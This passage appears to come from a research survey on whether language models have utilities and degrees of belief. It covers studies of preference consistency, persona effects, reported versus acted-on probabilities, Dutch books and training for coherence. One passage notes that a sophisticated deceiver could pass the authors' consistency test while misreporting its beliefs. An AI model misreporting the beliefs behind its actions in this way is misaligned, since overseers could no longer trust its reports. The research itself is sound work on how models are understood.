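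| First prompt | Second prompt | Share of comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome | Low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do well | Does not | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance. The models could evidently do better, since they did when urged to. Neither larger differences in utility nor letting the models reason before writing essays helped. The models did no better work with the prospect of saving 1,000 lives than in a competition with nothing at stake.

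Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the measured utilities are not desires that motivate the models. But an action depends on belief as well as desire, and perhaps the models didn't believe that a sponsor would save anyone. If a model loses nothing by taking extra care, however, even a small probability of saving 1,000 people would be reason enough to take it, so this can't be the whole explanation. The models also did worse work when the promised outcome was harmful, so they did not simply ignore the promise. This may be because they were trained not to assist with harm, rather than because they calculated the consequences.

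### Generous in surveys, selfish in games

A model's choices may still be consistent within one kind of task. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B on 15 sets of questions like those economists use to measure people's preferences, and on three games about contributing to shared goods. It estimated how much weight each model gave to its own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment, allowing for short-sighted planning and random mistakes so that errors weren't counted as preferences.

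When answering the questions, all three models valued their partner's payoff about as much as their own and gave the environment a high weight. In the games, they gave their partner's payoff almost no weight and the environment less weight than before. Strategy can't easily explain this difference, because their partner followed a known rule and keeping more in the last round couldn't bring any later gain. The models still took more for themselves in that round than their answers predicted.

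However, the weights and error rates estimated in one game helped predict choices in the others. The models therefore behaved somewhat consistently across games, which the questions did not detect. Perhaps a model plays for its own payoff when a task is called a "game", but answers a survey as a considerate person would.

### Costs inferred from diagnoses

Yamin and colleagues used their method to infer losses from four models' diagnoses and reported probabilities. The models could also defer the decision. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a missed illness a loss of 4 and deferring a loss of 0.5. If the probability of illness is p, diagnosing it has an expected loss of 1 − p and ruling it out has an expected loss of 4p. To minimize expected loss, a model should rule out the illness when p is below 0.125, diagnose it when p is above 0.5 and defer in between.

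The table shows how often the models' decisions were best under three sets of costs. The first set is a model's stated costs. The researchers inferred the second from its ordinary decisions, and the third from decisions it made when the prompt included its own earlier estimate of the probability.

| Model | Stated costs | Inferred costs | Inferred costs, probability in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
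| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |

The models were therefore poor at describing the costs that explained their own decisions. The middle column somewhat overstates their consistency, because in some tasks they almost always deferred, and any set of costs that assigns a low enough cost to deferring will fit those decisions. When the prompt included the probability, the models deferred less and their decisions fitted the inferred costs better.

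But the inferred costs then changed. The models acted as if deferring had become worse compared with a wrong diagnosis, although the prompt had only repeated their own probability estimate. No single set of costs fits both situations, unless the models based their ordinary decisions on a probability other than the one they reported. Telling the models which costs to use usually moved the inferred costs in the right direction, but often too far or not far enough, and sometimes the wrong way.

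### Who has the utilities?

A jay has one body and one history, but a language model's utilities could belong to the trained network, to a single conversation or to the character the network is playing.

Most of these experiments pool answers from separate conversations, which raises a problem similar to the one with Katzen and colleagues' averages over many worms. Conversations have more in common than different worms do, because they all start from the same network. They are more like repeated tests on one animal whose memory is erased each time. But if a model firmly preferred a car to $3,000 in half of all conversations and firmly preferred the money in the other half, the pooled answers would still misleadingly look like indifference.

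Researchers could instead ask for many choices within one conversation, but the model would then see its earlier answers and might make its later ones consistent with them. A trader could exploit circular preferences only within a single conversation, or with a system that keeps its possessions between conversations.

A language model's utilities depend heavily on the character it is given. Mazeika and colleagues told a model that it was a particular American politician and measured its utilities again. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those of the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and at 0.13 with those of the simulated Donald Trump. Abels and colleagues described 24 sets of priorities to their models, and the models' choices in the games broadly reflected these priorities. A model can also answer for a real person who has described her preferences,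 but *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) argues that no single stable utility reproduces such judgements.

If the network has utilities of its own, they must be compatible with playing characters who want opposite things. When researchers measure preferences without assigning a character, they may be measuring those of the default character, the helpful assistant.

The characters may still rely on some of the same internal processes. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* describes a pattern of internal activity in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B that tracks the model's task preferences as its prompt changes. According to a summary from MATS, a research training programme, researchers identified the pattern using the assistant and could then use it to predict and alter the choices of other characters, including an evil one whose preferences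 tended to be the reverse of the assistant's.

This pattern might work like the common currency that Spurrett describes in animals, with each character putting different values on the same scale. But it might instead represent a prediction of what the current character would choose, which is a belief rather than a desire. Researchers could test this by asking the assistant to predict the evil character's choices without playing it. The pattern would look more like a prediction if it then matched the evil character's preferences, and more like the utility of whichever character the network is playing if it still matched the assistant's.

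## Do language models act on the probabilities they report?

Yamin and colleagues treated the probabilities that language models reported as the models' beliefs in order to infer the utilities behind their diagnoses. If a model reports a probability of 0.4 but decides as though it were 0.7, the inferred utilities will be wrong. We can tell how likely a jay thinks the feeder is to be full only from its choices, whereas a language model can also report a probability when asked, though that probability may have little to do with its choices.

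### Three probabilities in one model

Suppose a model reads a patient's notes. We could look for its degree of belief that the patient has heart disease in three places:

- The *next-word probability*. A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. After "Does this patient have heart disease?", it might give "Yes" a probability of 0.5.
- The *reported probability*. When asked how likely heart disease is, the model might write "40%".
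- The *decision probability*, which would explain what the model does. If it minds false alarms and missed illnesses equally and diagnoses heart disease, this probability is at least 0.5.

Only the decision probability has the role that Ramsey and Savage gave to subjective probability. The next-word probability is about the text, not the patient. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) considered several rules for converting it into a degree of belief and rejected them all. Suppose the model gives "Yes" 0.5, "yes" 0.1, "No" 0.2, "probably" 0.15 and irrelevant words 0.05. Counting only "Yes" gives a belief of 0.5, but "yes" means the same thing, and adding it gives 0.6. The affirmative and negative answers together total 0.8, so we might divide 0.6 by 0.8 and get 0.75. But this ignores "probably", which also expresses an opinion about the patient,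 and there is no obvious way to combine it with the others. Rewording the question can also change all these numbers.

A language model may report a probability of 40% once and 55% the next time, because it picks each token at random according to its next-token probabilities. Researchers can ask many times and look at the spread of answers, but the spread depends on a setting called temperature, which the user chooses. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.75 and "No" 0.25 at a temperature of 1, "Yes" has 0.90 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.63 at a temperature of 2. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, but they know of no reason why the spread should then match a degree of belief.

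Keeling and Street also doubt whether language models have degrees of belief to measure. A model learns to imitate what people write, including their reports of confidence, so its reports are weak evidence that it has degrees of belief. It would be better to argue that degrees of belief best explain one of the model's abilities, such as finding a way through a place described in text. But the model might do this using statistical patterns in language. Keeling and Street conclude that degrees of belief in language models are plausible but unproven, and that even if they exist, existing methods might measure them wrongly.

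### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubted that offering bets would reveal a language model's beliefs, since it can't receive the winnings and may not care about money. They proposed looking for beliefs in the network's internal activity, and gave four criteria that a belief-like state should meet to a reasonable degree:

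- *Accuracy.* The state is mostly right on questions whose answers the model should know.
- *Coherence.* It roughly obeys logic and the laws of probability, and rewording a sentence doesn't change it.
- *Uniformity.* The model represents truth in the same way whether the subject is cities or numbers.
- *Use.* The model relies on the state to determine what it writes.

A *probe*, a small program that reads a network's internal activity, can classify some sentences accurately without detecting truth. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained one to tell true sentences from false ones, and it did well on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France". But when Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences containing "not", its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probe had apparently found something that accompanied truth in the original sentences. Requiring coherence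 doesn't solve this problem, because a probe that tracks what most Westerners believe can be about as coherent as one that tracks truth.

Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal state by altering it. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If they change its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, it should recommend something else. Herrmann and Levinstein note that such tests are harder for beliefs than for grammar, because how a model acts on a belief also depends on its goals.

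Their criteria are for internal states, but researchers can also check whether a model's reports are coherent and whether its decisions fit them.

### Do the reports fit together?

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested two models, Qwen3.8-27B and Jev, which answers with probabilities instead of text. They asked the models about 160 items, each with exactly one correct label out of three. For each label X, the researchers asked whether the label was X and, separately, whether it was not X. The two probabilities should add up to 1.

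| | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Both answers on the same side of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 6.7% of pairs |
| Qwen, reported probabilities | 0.122 | 11.9% |
| Qwen, next-word probabilities | 0.293 | 41.7% |

Qwen's next-word probabilities usually added up to less than 1, and in 196 of the 480 pairs "no" was the more probable answer to both questions. The probabilities it reported added up to slightly more than 1 on average, so the direction of its error on the same questions depended on how the researchers obtained the probability. Jev did better but was not coherent either. Its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, and its errors on the pairs were about five times what random variation between repeated answers would produce.

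An agent with incoherent probabilities can be exploited by a *Dutch book*, a set of bets on which it loses money whatever happens. Suppose a model gives a stock a 0.7 probability of rising and a 0.6 probability of not rising, and will pay $0.70 and $0.60 for tickets that return $1 if the corresponding event occurs. A bettor can sell it both tickets for $1.30 and will have to pay back exactly $1. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) calculated such profits from GPT-OSS-120B's answers to 14 questions on each of 100 stock-days. The sure profit averaged about 0.2% of the money staked and reached 1% in six cases. Rounding could explain at most 0.005%, so the model's forecasts were incoherent, though usually only slightly.

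These bets show only whether the forecasts fit together. A model could give perfectly coherent forecasts and ignore them whenever it had to act.

### Testing reports against decisions

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether a model's reported probabilities could be the beliefs behind its decisions. They gave the model a patient's details and asked for the probability of an illness. Then, in a separate conversation where the model could not see its earlier report, they gave it the same details and asked it to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. The researchers knew which patients were ill, and checked whether two conditions held.

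The first is that, among patients with the same reported probability, the model's action should not help predict who is ill. Suppose a model reports a 0.3 probability of illness for each of 100 patients, 30 of whom are ill. It diagnoses the illness in 50 of them and rules it out in the rest. If the report includes everything the model used to judge who was ill, each group should contain about 15 ill patients. If the diagnosed group contains 25 ill patients and the other group contains 5, the model's decisions used information that its report left out.

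The second condition is that the model's actions should shift steadily as the reported probability rises. We can't require every action to become more common or less common throughout, because a sensible model may defer most often in the middle. So we give each action a number for how much better it is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy. For example, we might use 1 for diagnosing, 0 for deferring and −1 for ruling out:

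| Reported probability | Rule out | Defer | Diagnose | Average number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% | 0% | −0.8 |
| Middle | 30% | 50% | 20% | −0.1 |
| High | 0% | 30% | 70% | 0.7 |

The average rises from row to row, so these choices pass. Yamin and colleagues searched for any set of numbers, not all the same, that would make the average rise, and counted a violation only if none existed.

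The tester can check both conditions without knowing the model's utility function. A patient's details affect an expected utility maximizer's choice only by changing the probability of illness, so it faces the same choice with any two patients who have the same probability, whatever utility it assigns to false alarms. An agent that sometimes makes random mistakes might treat two such patients differently, but its mistakes wouldn't depend on which patients are ill.

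This reasoning fails if utility can depend on the evidence. Any behaviour would then pass the test, because it would fit the trivial utility function that rewards a system for doing whatever it does. In a less contrived case, a model might report a 0.3 probability of illness for both a young patient and an old one but diagnose only the old one. It may believe the old patient is more likely to be ill, or it may give more weight to missing an illness in old people. We can't tell which from its choices, so Yamin and colleagues count any such difference as part of its belief if it helps predict who is ill. A model that reported its beliefs sincerely but gave more weight to missing an illness in old patients could therefore fail the test.

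### How the models did

The researchers used four diagnosis tasks. Two were based on real records of heart disease and diabetes, and two on statistical models that a pediatrics expert had built for fever and crying. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases per task, with five repetitions.

The first condition failed in all 16 combinations of model and task. To measure how large the failures were, Yamin and colleagues trained a program to predict illness from the report alone, and then from the report and the action together. Adding the action reduced the prediction error by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The reduction varied widely between tasks. For heart disease it ranged from 10% to 22%, so even the stronger models' reports left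 out a good deal of information that their actions reflected. In eight of the 16 combinations, adding the action did not clearly improve the prediction.

The second condition held strictly in nine combinations. In six more, the results were consistent with the average never falling, but did not show that it rose at every step. The condition failed only for Llama on fever, by a small margin. So the reports were usually related to decisions in the right way, even though they were incomplete.

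A small failure of the first condition may mean only that a report is imprecise. Suppose a model's degree of belief is 0.33 for some patients and 0.27 for others, and it reports both as 0.3. If its beliefs are accurate and it diagnoses only the first group, the patients it diagnoses will be ill slightly more often than the others. The model then fails the condition only because it rounded its reports.

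Passing doesn't prove that a model reports the probabilities it uses either. A model that halved every probability before reporting it would still pass both conditions, because patients with the same report would have the same unhalved probability of illness, and the model's actions would still shift steadily as the report rose. If it diagnosed illness above an unhalved probability of 0.5, the tester would see a threshold of 0.25 and wrongly conclude that it treats a missed illness as three times as bad as a false alarm. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model that passes behaves just like some nearly rational agent that holds the reported beliefs, but they accept that a sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

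They also tested whether the models' reported probabilities obeyed the law of total probability. If a patient has a 0.3 chance of being a smoker, and the probability of illness is 0.4 for a smoker and 0.1 for a non-smoker, the patient's overall probability of illness should be 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19. The models usually departed from this law by much more than an ordinary statistical predictor did. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one, so a model can act on a probability it reports even when that probability is inconsistent with its other reports.

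### Bets and penalties

If the stakes were stated, the tester would not have to infer how much the model cares about each outcome, and could therefore detect the model that halves its reports. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) had models bet on prediction-market questions, where the price of a contract serves as a probability. If a contract that pays a dollar costs 50 cents, a model that reports 0.7 should buy it. The models often did not bet in the direction their reports implied.

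Experiments that penalise wrong answers give similar results. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9 and declining to answer scores 0. A model should answer only if its probability of being right is above 0.9. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence was often a useful guide to their accuracy, yet they mostly kept answering when penalties were high. They would have done better with a simple rule of answering only when their stated confidence was above a cut-off.

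Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, adapted a method from research on perceptual decisions, similar to the one in which monkeys could choose a smaller but certain drink. Four models answered questions, reported their confidence in each answer, and then either gave the answer to a user or abstained. Their confidence was more closely related to whether they gave the answer than to whether it was correct. Reported confidence therefore helps to predict what a model will do, but it may express something more like an intention than a belief.

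### One number behind sixteen answers

A single disagreement between a model's reported probability and its bet can have many causes, including a badly worded question. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) therefore treated every answer as a noisy sign of a hidden degree of belief, z, and tested whether one value of z could predict many answers.

They used three tasks: deciding whether to test patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each of 500 cases per task. In some questions they asked for a probability, as a number or in words, and in others they asked for a decision. Some of the decision questions included a probability threshold for acting, how bad each mistake would be, or the terms of a bet. These can be different ways of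 describing the same decision. For example, if missing an illness is twice as bad as a false alarm, it is right to act when the probability of illness is above one third.

They assumed that a higher z makes the model more likely to act. For decisions with a stated or implied threshold τ, the formula was

log-odds of acting = α + β × (log-odds of z − log-odds of τ).

Suppose α is 0, β is 3 and the threshold is one third. If z is one half, its odds are 1 to 1, twice the threshold's odds of 1 to 2. The odds of acting are then 2³, or 8 to 1, so the model should act 89% of the time. If z is exactly one third, it should act half the time. A higher β makes the switch at the threshold sharper.

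Smolin and Wilder inferred z from a model's answers to the probability questions and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, but they were much worse for less capable models. In the most capable models, the predictions remained accurate when the researchers fitted the formula to two of the tasks and tested it on the third, using a way of describing the stakes that they had also left out of the fitting. Reported probabilities were fairly good measurements of z.

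This is the best evidence so far for the interpretationist claim about language models. It is like offering the jay bets in seeds, water and time with a mate, and finding that one probability explains all its choices. The hidden number, z, had to predict the answers through a simple rule; without that restriction, one number could in principle encode almost any set of answers. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. The result doesn't show that the network contains a separate state corresponding to z.

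The probability a model reports also changes within a conversation. Smolin and Wilder let a model reason for a while, then ran several continuations from that point and asked for the model's beliefs in each. They found that beliefs changed meaningfully as the reasoning went on. A degree of belief may therefore belong to a particular point in a conversation rather than to the network as a whole.

### Is the belief wrong, or the decision?

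In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) used tasks in which they knew the correct probability, and they told the model how much loss each mistake would cause. This let them distinguish losses due to a wrong reported probability from losses due to an action that didn't fit the reported probability.

For example, suppose the correct probability of an event is 0.4, the penalty for a false alarm is 3 and the penalty for a miss is 7. The expected penalty is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 for acting and 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 for not acting, so the model should act. If it reports 0.2, which is below the threshold of 0.3, its report implies not acting. Following the report would add 1 to the expected penalty, so the first part of the loss is 1. If the model acts anyway, its total loss is 0, so the second part is −1. A negative second part suggests that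 the model based its decision on a better probability than the one it reported.

On simple problems, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning and several other leading models made no errors of either kind. When the evidence was more complicated, these models lost mostly because their reports were wrong. GPT-5.5 without reasoning often failed to choose the action that its report implied, even on simple problems. When GPT-5.5 was given the probability and asked only for the decision, it reliably chose the best action with reasoning, but without reasoning its choice fitted the probability only 87% to 90% of the time. Some of its mistakes without reasoning therefore came from handling the costs badly, not from a hidden belief.

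### Training models to follow their reports

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) found that six small models were much less coherent. In one case, the model had to decide whether to support a student who might drop out. Unnecessary support cost 100 and failing to prevent a dropout cost 1,000, so the model should offer support if the probability of dropping out was above 100/1,100, or about 0.09. The researchers described the same stakes in eight ways, including as insurance, a bet and a trade.

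When asked for a direct answer, each model made decisions that contradicted the probability it gave in the same answer between a quarter and a half of the time. Stating the stakes changed the models' reported probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24, after allowing for random variation, even though the evidence about the student was the same. Decision theory treats the probability that a student drops out as independent of how bad that outcome would be.

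The researchers then trained each model on its own earlier probabilities, paired with the actions that those probabilities made best. Three of the models, when also trained to write out the calculation, chose the wrong action in fewer than 2% of cases with familiar descriptions. Models trained to give short answers did almost as well on new subjects as on familiar ones. But when training left out a whole class of descriptions, such as bets and trades, these models' choices still contradicted their probabilities in 16% to 43% of cases, so they had not fully learned to compare expected costs.

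Yamin and colleagues also replaced one or both costs with irrelevant sentences in half of the problems. Before training, models that were asked for a direct answer correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in 11% to 43% of cases. Training on short answers raised this to at least 85%. The trained models had therefore learned to do more than produce an action whenever a problem looked familiar.

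Sun and colleagues compared several kinds of training on Qwen3-8B. Rewarding the model only for good decisions improved its decisions but barely improved its reported probabilities. It may have learned to choose actions directly from the evidence and costs, and the benefit was much smaller when it had to report a probability first. In another version, the model reported a probability and then earned a reward for acting on it. This worked well if the report stayed in the conversation, but less well if the researchers asked for the decision separately, because the model had partly learned to rely on reading its earlier answer.

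Rewarding a model's reports on some examples and its decisions on others improved both, whether or not the model could see its report when it decided. We would expect this if one internal estimate served both purposes, but two separately learned skills could also produce it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could alter the internal activity that determines the report and check whether decisions in a separate conversation change to match.

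### Coherence or imitation?

A sceptic could say that a model trained to be coherent only imitates an agent with beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein answer a similar objection, that a system trained to predict words can't be tracking the truth. A system can learn to do what training rewards in more than one way. Natural selection favoured reproduction, and people came to track the truth partly because doing so helped them reproduce. Training can likewise give a model a degree of belief that it uses, or a set of habits that resemble one. An interpretationist would decide between these by how far the model's coherence extends, and would count the models' trouble with unfamiliar descriptions of the stakes as evidence against their having degrees of belief.

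Training can make a model's probabilities coherent without giving it much of a belief. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes training models to withstand Dutch books. But a model that gave each of three possible labels a probability of one third, whatever the evidence, would also withstand any Dutch book on those labels. Because its forecasts would be useless, Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy as well as coherence.

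Other training has effects that simple copying would not explain. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes training ten models on immediate reactions that stem from a single core belief. The models' choices on other measures then shifted towards the same belief. Part of this effect depended on the role the models played, since it fell to between 44% and 88% of its original size in roles that had not appeared in training.

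Dretske's condition is harder to meet. It requires that a state came to control behaviour because of what it indicated about the world. Yamin and colleagues deliberately did not tell their models which students had dropped out, because they wanted decisions to fit the models' own probabilities. Earlier training may have given those probabilities some influence on the models' decisions because they were accurate, but the new training would have strengthened that influence just as much if the models had been wrong about every student.
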